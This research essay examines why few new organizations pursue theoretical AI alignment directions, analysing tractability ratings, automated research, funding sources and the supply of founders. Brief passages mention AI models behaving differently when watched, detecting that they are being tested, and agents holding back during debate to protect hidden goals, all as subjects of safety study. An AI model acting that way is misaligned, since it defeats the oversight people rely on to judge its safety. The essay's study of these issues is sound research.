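The definition of tractability puts theory at a disadvantage. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it disadvantages any direction unlikely to produce usable results within two years. In research on debate, for example, Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, and the first protocol proven to avoid it for some questions appeared in 2023. A funder who paid for two years of work on the problem starting in 2020 might have had no results at the end. The word "measurable" also favors evaluations, which produce numbers from the start, while a theorist can spend a year discovering that a definition was wrong.

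The budget also makes the scores harder to interpret. Ten million dollars over two years is $5 million a year, a little less than MIRI used to spend. An evaluations group could use that money to hire engineers and rent computers, but an agent foundations group might not find enough suitable people to hire. A rater who believed that only 20 people in the world could do the work would give it a low score even if the problem was solvable, and the score would be evidence of a shortage of people.

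Engineering problems as well as theoretical ones can do badly under this definition. Access control and interface hardening, which means restricting who and what can reach a model's weights, had the largest gap between importance (4.75) and tractability (2.75).

But there is a good argument for a short horizon. If superintelligence is three years away, research that needs ten years will come too late to help, however promising it is. MIRI stopped supporting agent foundations largely because of this argument, whose strength depends on how accurate the forecast is.

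O'Brien and colleagues still recommended funding some of the neglected directions. For grants of under $10 million over the following two years, they recommended "scalable oversight tools" and "multi-agent testbeds" alongside evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They evidently thought that at least the practical side of both directions was workable on that budget.

### Did doubts keep founders away?

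If low tractability kept founders away, areas with similar scores should have attracted similar numbers of founders. Interpretability is an exception. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the parts of a network that represent a concept or carry out a calculation, scored 3.43 for importance and 3.17 for tractability, one place below embedded agency, a topic in agent foundations. Yet interpretability gained seven new organizations, while agent foundations gained only one or two tiny ones.

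Two other cases support the same conclusion. Developmental interpretability, the specialty of Timaeus, scored 3.29 for tractability, almost the same as ELK. Formal verification of AI systems scored 3.09, the same as embedded agency, but ARIA put £59 million into this kind of research.

These comparisons have weaknesses. Many founders made their decisions before the survey, and average opinion may have changed by 2025. Interpretability founders could also point to testing and applying interpretability methods, a more promising area that scored 4.00 for tractability. And a founder needs only one enthusiastic funder, not a good average score. Raters disagreed about feature and circuit analysis more than about almost anything else, so some must have been very optimistic. Embedded agency was not among the ten areas with the most disagreement, which may mean it had fewer strong supporters.

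Even so, people clearly founded organizations despite doubts about tractability when a direction had other attractions. Interpretability has immediate uses on existing models, and an engineer can start contributing without years of study. The scores can't separate those advantages from the prospect of success.

Researchers' results in these directions are a better test of whether the doubts were correct. A few theorists working on debate found several ways around obfuscated arguments, although every one of these methods needs strong assumptions. Researchers scaled assistance games from a handful of possible goals in 2018 to more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in 2025. Predictions of no progress in either direction were therefore wrong. The doubts are better supported in agent foundations, where Dovetail's leader reported no result of his own after three years, and in the worst-case version of ELK, which remains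 unsolved.

### Does theory fit how companies build AI?

A commenter on *PSA*, the June 2026 post about how few people work directly on aligning superintelligence, gave a more specific reason for pessimism. According to the commenter, people five years earlier assumed that human-level AI would require fundamental insights into intelligence, and hoped the same insights would show how to steer it. Companies then got most of the way there with computing power, data, and trial and error. If nobody needs a theory of intelligence to build AI, it is hard to see where an abstract theory of alignment would fit. The commenter thought good alignment research now addresses narrow questions, such as whether people can tell from a model's reasoning that it is going wrong.

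One person replied that this doesn't apply to ARC, which plans to use its methods on language models. Ten years earlier, this person had thought that systems of this kind might reach human-level intelligence, and believed that many other alignment theorists had too. On this account, incremental work attracts more people as AI improves because today's problems become more like the long-term ones. A theoretical direction could then lose people because the alternatives got better, even if it didn't become any harder.

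The reply also applies to most of the other neglected directions. Debate is a way to train language models, and multi-agent researchers study agents that companies already deploy. The objection is strongest against agent foundations, which has few theorems that apply to trained networks.

A commenter in the thread then claimed that nearly every science since the eighteenth century had grown out of trial and error with only a narrow understanding, and that theory had usually come much later. Others added in support that food canning came about 50 years before germ theory, and steam engines about 100 years before thermodynamics. The main counterexample was general relativity, which Einstein developed largely from theoretical principles. Another was the stealth aircraft, whose shape engineers worked out mainly by calculation. The commenter who raised it proposed asking whether the project would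 still have been possible if experiments had become extremely expensive. By that test, engineers could have developed a stealth aircraft without many experiments, but no realistic amount of trial and error would have produced one without the theory.

The history matters less than whether people can recover from their mistakes. One commenter noted that research on explosives continued after an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people. Another agreed that theory without experiments has a poor record and would probably fail, but still preferred it because they saw the only alternative as experimenting on a superintelligence that might kill everyone. One response was that researchers can experiment on weaker systems and hope that the lessons carry over. Much of alignment theory is meant to establish whether they will, so this part of the dispute remains unresolved.

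Most of the argument is about importance rather than tractability. How easy a theory is to advance is a separate question from how useful it would be, but a founder who expects nobody to use the results has little reason to start, however tractable the work is. Resolution, which has strong reasons to be optimistic about theory, acknowledges that no nonprofit working on it has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models.

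### What automated research could change

Since O'Brien and colleagues finished collecting ratings in March 2025, AI systems have taken over part of the work, so the same $10 million could buy more progress. Resolution cites better coding agents and models that do original mathematics. One such model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

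Resolution also argues that theory makes automated research more reliable. Agents can produce far more ideas than people can check, and many will only look like progress. Experiments filter out some of the bad ideas, and proofs filter out others, since an idea that happens to do well in a test may still fail when someone tries to prove that it works. The founders loosely estimate that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments".

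Suppose agents produce 10,000 ideas, of which 500 are sound. When the ideas are tested by experiment, all the sound ones and a tenth of the others pass. The same proportions pass when they are tested by attempted proof.

| Check | Sound ideas accepted | Unsound ideas accepted | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Experiments | 500 | 950 | 34% |
| Experiments and proofs, with unrelated errors | 500 | 95 | 84% |
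| Experiments and proofs, when half the ideas that fool one fool both | 500 | 475 | 51% |

Adding proofs helps in both cases, but much less when the two checks share mistakes. For example, an experiment and a proof might both assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being watched.

Shared mistakes are one of the main concerns in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). It argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the agents doing the research is trying to deceive anyone. Two of the paper's authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped found Resolution and intend to automate alignment research anyway.

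Their argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has a clear standard of success, such as proving a stated result or writing code for an experiment. A fuzzy task doesn't, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, like deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give three examples from alignment:

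- deciding how much a test result reveals about what a system will do in situations too dangerous to test
- combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw
- choosing which research directions deserve more work

Training agents on human approval won't fix errors in these tasks, because the errors that survive are the ones people fail to notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Agents that share weights and training are likely to repeat one another's mistakes. In most sciences, later work would expose such errors, but in alignment a company might deploy the system before that happens.

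### Proving a theorem and choosing one

Theory turns part of alignment research into well-defined tasks, since a computer can check a formal proof, but someone still has to choose what to prove. For example, formal checking can catch mistakes like the one in the prover-estimator debate theorem's original definition of stability, but it can't determine whether the arguments people care about are stable. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and say that models don't yet have this kind of judgment to the same degree as the best researchers.

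Experiments on AI research ability support this division. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data, and measured how well they chose experiments. A separate AI system wrote and ran the code, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison much. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each problem (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. But Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems and chose them for their quick feedback and easily checked results.

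Automated alignment research has also worked under such conditions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents reduced ten known failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Existing benchmarks or automated audits could measure every failure, and the paper cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research.

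Models do worse when they have to judge which research is worthwhile. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety experiments. Experienced researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Nearly all the models' results were indistinguishable from chance.

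This is weaker evidence about theory than it appears. All the proposals were for experiments, and answers were judged against researchers' preferences, since nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, when the two proposals addressed different questions.

Baig and colleagues' results also weaken the claim that funders judged tractability correctly. Before discussing the proposals, and with less confident answers included, experienced researchers agreed on which proposal was better only about 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Grantmakers may have more information and choose between proposals that differ more. But if experts can't agree about experiments, their judgments about theoretical programs that may take ten years are probably not very reliable either.

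*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six AI models read the literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, then compared the proposals with papers from 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated them below the human papers, and the gap was largest on chance of success. The lowest-rated proposals were those whose ideas matched no human paper, so the models probably hadn't found good opportunities that people had missed. This is discouraging for a neglected direction, where there are few papers to build on.

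AI should therefore help more with debate theory, which already has many precise open problems, than with agent foundations, which has fewer. Resolution reports that ARC's work on heuristic explanations also keeps producing conjectures in complexity theory. In value learning, AI agents could prove more theorems about what a machine can infer under given assumptions about people, but someone would still have to decide which assumptions are true.

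Automation also makes scalable oversight, one of the neglected directions, more important. Anthropic notes in *automated alignment researchers* that people have mostly discussed scalable oversight in theoretical terms, and expects this to change as models write more code than anyone can follow. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for fuzzy research tasks: improve oversight, or train the agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. But existing oversight methods such as debate assume that the answers to smaller questions are straightforward to combine, which isn't true when the answers are uncertain and may all be wrong for the same reason. Solving that problem would take new theory, and researchers would need at least part of that theory before they could safely leave the rest to AI.

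## The explanation from missing funders

A theorist who tried to found an organization in 2023 could have gone unfunded for several reasons. Donors may have had too little money for AI safety as a whole. They may have had enough but doubted that theory was a good use of it. Or they may have been open to funding theory but had no one on staff with the time and knowledge to judge proposals. A bigger total budget would have solved only the first of these problems.

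### How much money there was

Money for technical research was scarce at the start of the period. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, which ended its charitable Future Fund. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, had lost all three of its technical grantmakers in 2021. Ajeya Cotra took over the work in late 2022 and spent the first months on emergency grants to groups that had counted on the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022, and by October 2023 it had recommended a similar amount for that year. Its technical giving then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

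Small theory groups are cheap by comparison. If each of the five neglected directions had gained one group of five people, at $200,000 per person per year, all 25 people would have cost $5 million a year.

| Year | Open Philanthropy's technical grants | Share needed for the five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $25 million | 20% |
| 2024 | $46 million | 11% |
| 2025 | $157 million | 3% |

The five groups would have taken a fifth of the budget at the 2022 level, but only 3% by 2025. An overall shortage of money is therefore a reasonable explanation for 2023 but a poor one for 2025, at least for groups of this size.

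Other donors have grown too. The next table gives estimates from August 2026 of what the main funders spend on AI safety, including policy work and training as well as research.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
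| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |
| BlueDot Impact | none | $4 million |

Among smaller funds, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives roughly $10 million a year and the Long-Term Future Fund gives roughly $3 million. Some money appears twice in these figures because funders also give through one another.

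Several of the numbers are little more than informed guesses. Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 covers only the grants it has published. Longview's figure for 2026 assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants by August and planned to give $1 billion across all its causes. Coefficient Giving's statements about its $1 billion for 2026 also differ, and at least one describes the money as covering severe biological risks as well as AI.

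### Depending on one large funder

Coefficient Giving provided nearly three-quarters of the 2025 money in the table. A direction that its staff doubted was hard to fund from the rest, partly because most other funders make much smaller grants. Coefficient Giving's published grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025, compared with about $390,000 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $26,000 for Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund gives between $5,000 and $200,000. A group that needed $1.5 million and could not get a grant from Coefficient Giving would have needed about four average grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, or nearly 60 from Manifund. An individual theorist could live on one small grant, which fits the pattern in agent foundations, where independent researchers did much of the work.

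Concentration also matters when everyone gives grants of the same size. If each funder has a 20% chance of believing in a direction, the direction has a 20% chance of finding support with one possible funder and a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) with five who decide independently. In practice the gain would be smaller, because AI safety funders talk to the same experts and read the same research.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to get some of this benefit within a single fund. According to its explanation of the second round of 2023, each recommender states how valuable it would be to give each applicant more money. An algorithm then allocates money according to each recommender's values in turn. One enthusiast can therefore get money for a theory group that the other recommenders would have left out. The donors decide how far to defer to each recommender, so an enthusiast they don't trust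 has little effect.

In his CEO letter, Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger wrote that the organization spreads its bets on AI and has no single account of how to make AI go well. He also warned against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. But an open-minded funder still has to decide which unfamiliar proposals are good.

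### The theory that funders chose

In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked for alignment projects "that work with deep learning systems". It listed four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making AI truthful and honest. A project on debate could have fit under human feedback, and one on latent knowledge under honesty, but agent foundations had no obvious place in the list.

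The next big call, in early 2025, was broader. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available for good applications, and offered seed money for new research organizations. Its *TAIS RFP* described 21 research areas, including two under the heading "trust from first principles". One was the theory of inductive biases, which are a training method's tendencies to find some solutions rather than others. The other was estimating rare misbehavior from a model's internals, which closely resembles ARC's work on low-probability estimation. Another area, "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", was vague enough to include almost any ambitious theory.

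From early 2025, the largest funder was offering money to start organizations and had named some theoretical topics that interested it. If founders with theoretical plans had only been waiting for money, several new groups should have appeared within about a year. McAleese's list ends in September 2025, too early to test this properly. The guide also starred the funder's favorite topics and warned of a high bar for some others, so some theorists may have decided not to apply.

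Most of the growth in Coefficient Giving's technical budget had little to do with theory. According to the CEO letter, the field had previously lacked useful lines of research, but better AI had made experimental safety work more tractable, so money and people were now the main limits on progress. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. That is about a quarter of its technical giving that year, and it includes experiments as well as theory.

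Open Philanthropy funded some theory. In *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, records two grants from January 2025 totaling $1,557,000. Open Philanthropy also lists a $1,650,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity, which probably supported Li's work on debate. By comparison, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, which mostly runs experiments.

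Timaeus, founded in 2023, is a good example of the kind of theory that could attract money. Its researchers use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Classical statistics assumes that each setting of a model's parameters produces different behavior. In a neural network, enormous numbers of settings can produce the same behavior, and the classical results fail. Singular learning theory shows that an ideal learner, one that weighs every setting by how well it explains the data, prefers the solution with the lowest value of roughly

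nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error, and λ measures its complexity. λ is low when many nearby parameter settings work almost equally well.

Suppose one solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 100, and a cruder one has an error of 0.11 and a λ of 20. With 10,000 examples, the totals are about 1,921 and 1,284, so the ideal learner selects the crude solution. With 100,000 examples, they are about 11,151 and 11,230, so it selects the accurate one. More data can therefore make a model switch solutions. A safety researcher would want to know when this will happen and what the model will do afterward, though real training only approximates the ideal learner.

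Singular learning theory is as mathematical as much of agent foundations, but it describes networks that companies train, and Timaeus has applied it to models with billions of parameters. Open Philanthropy's grant record thus suggests that a clear connection to deep learning mattered more than whether the work was theoretical or experimental, though this conclusion is tentative because it rests on a few grants. Evidence about refusals would be more useful, but most funders publish only the grants they make. Abram Demski, for example, had no grant a month after leaving MIRI, which could reflect slow decisions as easily as a refusal.

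### Who could judge the proposals

A funder that lacks expert staff can look as if it doubts the value of theory. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy was already advertising for a grantmaker who specialized in a subfield such as interpretability or alignment theory. Jake Mendel, who used to work on theoretical mathematics, joined about a year later. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) reported that the team still had only three people investigating grants.

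A colleague at Coefficient Giving commented that without Mendel it would have made fewer and less effective grants in interpretability and theory. The colleague knew these areas less well, so would have been slower to assess proposals, less able to improve them and less comfortable defending them to others. So for most of 2023 and 2024, theorists were applying to a funder that, by its own staff's account, was poorly equipped to assess them. The colleague suspected that Coefficient Giving was neglecting other areas of similar value for the same reason.

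The workload left little time to learn about unfamiliar research. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical grants in 2025. If three people had shared them equally, each would have had less than four working days per grant, including the time spent on proposals they turned down. In that time, an investigator who already understands a benchmark can assess a plan to build a better one, but deciding whether a new definition of agency is promising could take weeks.

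Another commenter, who had criticized Coefficient Giving and then spoken to its staff, concluded that it could fund the research favored by people with "strong technical models of the hard parts of alignment" but mostly didn't, because few of its grantmakers had such models. The commenter thought one more expert could double the amount of well-directed money. Many of the people the commenter recommended for such a job didn't want to give up research entirely, so the commenter suggested letting researchers distribute part of the budget themselves. The doubling is a guess by someone who wanted the funder to change its priorities, but it is consistent with the colleague's account of how much difference one specialist made.

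### The Alignment Project

Government money was the main alternative to Coefficient Giving. ARIA's £59 million program on mathematical guarantees was the larger source, but AISI's Alignment Project covered more of the neglected directions. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included ARIA, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Canada's AI safety institute. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later, raising the total to £27 million. AISI chose the first 60 projects from more than 800 applications, so the average project received about £450,000. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million per project, with computing credits also available.

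AISI has not published the share that went to theory. It says only that the projects span fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Some of them clearly belong to the neglected directions:

- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of rules, incentives and information to AI systems and the institutions around them. This overlaps with multi-agent safety.
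- John Duchi, Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari are studying what data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences, which is a question in value learning. Stanford MS&E, the university's department of management science and engineering, also reports a separate grant to Van Roy for a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system.

Other projects are harder to classify. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, are working on a training algorithm whose behavior should follow a known probability distribution, and will test it on large models. The share of the 60 projects that is theoretical could be anywhere from modest to large, depending on how one counts such mixtures of theory and experiment.

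OpenAI, which does little of this research itself, contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the fund. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argued that the field needs outside groups to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas, especially in case today's main methods stop working as AI improves. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that AI companies do hardly any theory because decades of machine learning have taught them that experiments work. If he is right, companies neglect theory out of habit as well as for commercial reasons, and they may fund it elsewhere even when they won't hire people to do it.

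The Alignment Project is good evidence that public bodies and companies were willing to pay for theory by 2025. But it funds projects, mostly by people who already have jobs. A professor can use £450,000 to hire two or three researchers for a couple of years, and gains nothing by leaving the university to do so. Such grants can increase the number of papers in a research direction without adding an organization. One recipient, LawZero, is a new nonprofit, but it already existed when it won the grant.

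The project is also a less secure source of funding than its size suggests. In early 2026, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* told applicants to expect another round that summer. By August, UK AISI considered a similar program unlikely in 2026, though it still planned grants for academics. This may be partly because several of the people behind the project had left by then to found Resolution.

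### Resolution

Resolution launched in June 2026 as Sequent. It says it changed its name because a friend of the founders had just started a formal verification company called Sequent. The new name refers to a method of finding proofs in logic and to a technique for simplifying singular shapes in geometry.

Founders Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts had worked at AISI, where Holness-Tofts led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile by MATS, which trains safety researchers. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, the other founders, came from Timaeus. Murfet had given up a tenured position in pure mathematics to work on singular learning theory there. Resolution is based in Berkeley, with researchers in London, Melbourne and elsewhere, and aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028.

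Its plan is to pursue several lines of research at once because none of them is likely to succeed alone. The launch announcement listed five:

- *Scalable oversight*, including debate and the complexity theory behind it.
- *Learning theory*, including singular learning theory.
- *Heuristic arguments*, the approach ARC uses to explain what models know.
- *Game theory*, which here includes agent foundations and programs that read each other's code.
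- *Personas*, or sets of traits that tend to appear together in a model's behavior. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may also start to praise dictators.

The list covers at least part of four neglected directions but leaves out value learning. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the initial research areas were learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. They did not include heuristic arguments or open-source game theory. Resolution has since looked for a philosopher through Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

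Resolution argues that these areas depend on one another. Learning theory, for instance, might show whether training can reach the safe equilibria that debate theorists describe. If superintelligence is three years away, researchers in separate organizations who exchange results every six months can do so only six times. Companies may also require security before giving outsiders their strongest models, and a large organization can share the cost of it across teams. A large organization also gives donors one place to send a lot of money.

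To keep some advantages of small groups, each research director will choose the direction, culture and staff of their division and report to Irving. The founders decided against joining an AI company partly because they may conclude that alignment is harder than companies believe, which would be easier to say loudly from outside. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed this independence and wrote in *Import AI 461* that organizations like this one improve the chances of having better alignment methods before AI starts improving itself.

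At launch, Resolution hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. Coefficient Giving gave it $160 million. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. The base grant includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers and to services the field shares. Coefficient Giving, the only funder for now, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

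That grant is slightly larger than everything Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025, and about three and a half times what it spent in 2024. The grant is also roughly 100 times the size of the January 2025 grants to Timaeus.

### Money, founders and better tools at once

The grant shows that Coefficient Giving was willing to fund at least some theory. It also makes slow decisions an unlikely explanation for gaps in 2026, at least for well-known applicants. It is much less clear whether a lack of money was the problem in 2023, because several things had changed by the time Resolution applied.

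Its founders had become more experienced. By 2026 Irving had led research at two AI companies and a government institute, and the Timaeus researchers had run their own organization for almost three years. AI had also become good enough at coding and mathematics for the automated research they plan. A $160 million grant would have been more than six times Open Philanthropy's technical budget for 2022. Perhaps it took more than one of these changes to produce this organization, though any one of them might have been enough to produce a smaller one.

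Chance also played a part. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he left AISI because his partner preferred to live in the United States. A researcher who has already decided to move gives up less by starting an organization. If the family had stayed in London, Resolution might not have existed for Coefficient Giving to fund in 2026, even if the funder had the same money and interest in theory.

Smaller cases are easier to interpret because less changed at once. Timaeus received its 2025 grants before AI could do much mathematics and while Coefficient Giving's technical team was still tiny. Dovetail grew when ARIA gave it more money, while its leader and the hard problems it worked on stayed the same. Modest sums paid for more theoretical work in both cases, so a lack of willing funders probably held some groups back. But both groups already existed, so neither case shows that funders were refusing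 people who planned new organizations.

Resolution's size may help explain why a funder with few staff could support it. Assessing a $160 million grant surely takes longer than assessing a $1.6 million one, but not 100 times as long. A funder short of staff can therefore give out far more money per hour of work by funding one large organization with famous founders than by funding many small ones with unknown founders. Resolution's founders acknowledge that large organizations have an advantage in raising money. They hope to offset it by recommending smaller groups to funders and perhaps by passing on more money themselves. The record grant is weak evidence that funding has become easier to get for a new group of four people working on value learning.

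Stan reported in September 2026 that Berger expects wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic had filed to do so. The new donors would make theorists less dependent on Coefficient Giving if they chose their own grants, but the effect would be smaller if they all took its advice.

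More theory organizations are forming. Researchers from cryptography and other fields have founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) to look for precise definitions of safety and mechanisms that provably meet them, as cryptographers did for secrecy. Like Resolution, RESI relies on the reputations of established researchers, so we can't tell from either organization whether a capable but unknown theorist could now raise the money to start a theory organization.

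## The explanation from missing founders

The earlier gaps may have had little to do with money if only established researchers, like the founders of Resolution and RESI, could have started a theory organization. On this explanation, very few people could both lead theoretical research and build an organization around it, and most of them preferred to do something else.

One person doesn't need to be good at both theory and management, because a theorist can found a group with a manager, much as ARC is now looking for a chief of staff to run everything except the research. But the theorist still has to be responsible for other people's work and salaries, and can't leave choosing other theorists to the manager.

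### Why researchers might not want to found

Ryan Kidd helped build MATS, which pairs trainees with experienced mentors. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Kidd argued that the field discourages founding in several ways. Researchers get higher status, more pay and better access to offices and advisers than founders do. People who worry about AI catastrophe also tend to be skeptical, cautious and interested in theory, a temperament poorly suited to winning over investors and launching products. And grantmakers slowed the growth of young organizations, sometimes on purpose. Kidd accepts that this was right in some cases but thinks it made founders doubt that anyone would fund an ambitious plan.

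If Kidd is right about temperament, the theoretical directions should have the greatest shortage of founders. But the evidence is thin. Kidd called the post "a lot of hot takes" and acknowledged having an interest in the matter as a founder. Cautious people who worried about AI also founded evaluations and interpretability groups, so caution explains the gaps only if theorists are more cautious than those founders.

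Kidd's figures from MATS show a bottleneck but not its cause. Applications from mentors were growing by 50% a year and applications from would-be researchers even faster, but the number of researchers MATS placed in the field was growing by only 25%. At that rate, a field grows about sixfold in eight years, while Kidd wanted at least tenfold growth, which takes about 33% a year. More founders would create more places for these people to work, but so would larger grants to existing groups.

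Kidd also disagreed that the field lacks research worth staffing. The post lists scalable oversight, cooperative AI and the safety of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, among the directions that could absorb more people. Kidd, who is close to the supply of new researchers, therefore thought that parts of three neglected directions were ready for more organizations.

### Whether good judgment is scarcer

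Oliver Habryka agreed that many more people should found organizations, but thought the scarce quality was strategic judgment. A safety nonprofit has no market to expose a bad plan, so its leader needs an independent understanding of the core problems. Habryka expected young people who were simply encouraged to "start an org" would mostly end up selling training environments to AI companies.

Kidd replied that only two such companies had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote it. The other side answered that the business had become highly profitable only recently, so the count would soon look worse. Neither side had data on how good the 150 organizations were.

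Habryka's view is more convincing for theory. Higher status for founders would probably produce more organizations overall, but people who found them for status are unlikely to choose a subject that takes years to learn and rarely produces visible results.

### What new researchers work on

Another commenter complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment and replaced them with mentors working on easy, useless ones. Kidd had already described a growing shift from theoretical to empirical mentors, though as a change in emphasis rather than a loss of quality. MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but expected to accept only 27% for winter 2026, so its preferences now have more influence on which directions gain new people.

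According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, theory was already a minority interest in the winter of 2023–24. Vanessa Kosoy was a mentor, and the program's ten research agendas included cooperative AI, provable AI safety and scalable oversight, but 52% of the 63 scholars' presentations featured interpretability. MATS planned to reduce that share.

The program grew to 98 fellows in the cohort that MATS's *Summer 2025* describes. For the 87 fellows of winter 2026, MATS (2026) sorted the final posters by topic:

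| Topic | Posters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 17 | 31% |
| Oversight and control | 13 | 24% |
| Governance and strategy | 8 | 15% |
| Agency | 6 | 11% |
| Evaluations | 6 | 11% |
| Security | 4 | 7% |

The agency posters were the closest to agent foundations. One showed how an agent can get stuck distrusting its own past and future selves, and another proved lower bounds on how much a system must know about the world to guarantee safety. The oversight posters were mostly experimental, including one on agents that hold back during debate to protect hidden goals.

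Many people want to do theory. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 687 people who selected the theory track for summer 2026, of whom 36 (5.2%) received offers. Of the 1,683 who selected the empirical track, 107 (6.4%) received offers. But applicants could select several tracks, and MATS made only 126 offers in total, so at least 17 of the successful applicants had selected both, and at most 19 had selected theory without empirical work.

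The complaint about mentors looks exaggerated by autumn 2026, when the MATS theory track offered eight streams, each with its own mentors. Four of them overlap with the neglected directions:

- Abram Demski's stream asks when people can justifiably trust an AI system.
- ARC's stream works on explaining how neural networks behave.
- Another stream looks for a theory of intelligence that can describe agents modeling, merging with or threatening one another.
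- A fourth studies when an AI system can prove that its outputs are correct, which is close to the theory of scalable oversight.

None is about value learning. The others cover the theory of deep learning, conceptual reasoning and AI welfare, so MATS's "theory" category is broader than the five directions.

Few new researchers are ready to lead an organization. In winter 2023–24, mentors judged that 16% of the 56 scholars they assessed could found a safety research organization, compared with 77% who could publish as first author at a top conference. If that 16% held for every topic, a cohort of 63 would have contained about five potential founders in interpretability. If 11% of the cohort had worked on agency, as in 2026, it would have contained about one potential founder in that area. If that person accepted a good job offer or was refused a grant, there could be nobody left to start an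 organization in agency research.

This rough estimate is consistent with seven new organizations in interpretability and one or two in agent foundations, but it doesn't establish that a shortage of founders was the original cause. Rocket and colleagues report that MATS couldn't afford to take as many scholars as its mentors wanted that winter, and that its budget depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors. A funder who doubted theory in 2023 could therefore have reduced the number of theorists ready to found an organization in 2025.

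### How a funder looks for founders

Coefficient Giving has written in the most detail about trying to find founders itself. In May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reported that the funder's staff were moving toward active grantmaking and had closed a call for proposals to make time for it. A new grantmaker could expect to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer person, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

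According to a footnote in the post, founders are in short supply, but grantmakers can find more of them by spending more time searching. Much of the success so far had come from people outside the staff's own networks, who went on to build large organizations. These people were already capable of founding something, but no one had asked them to.

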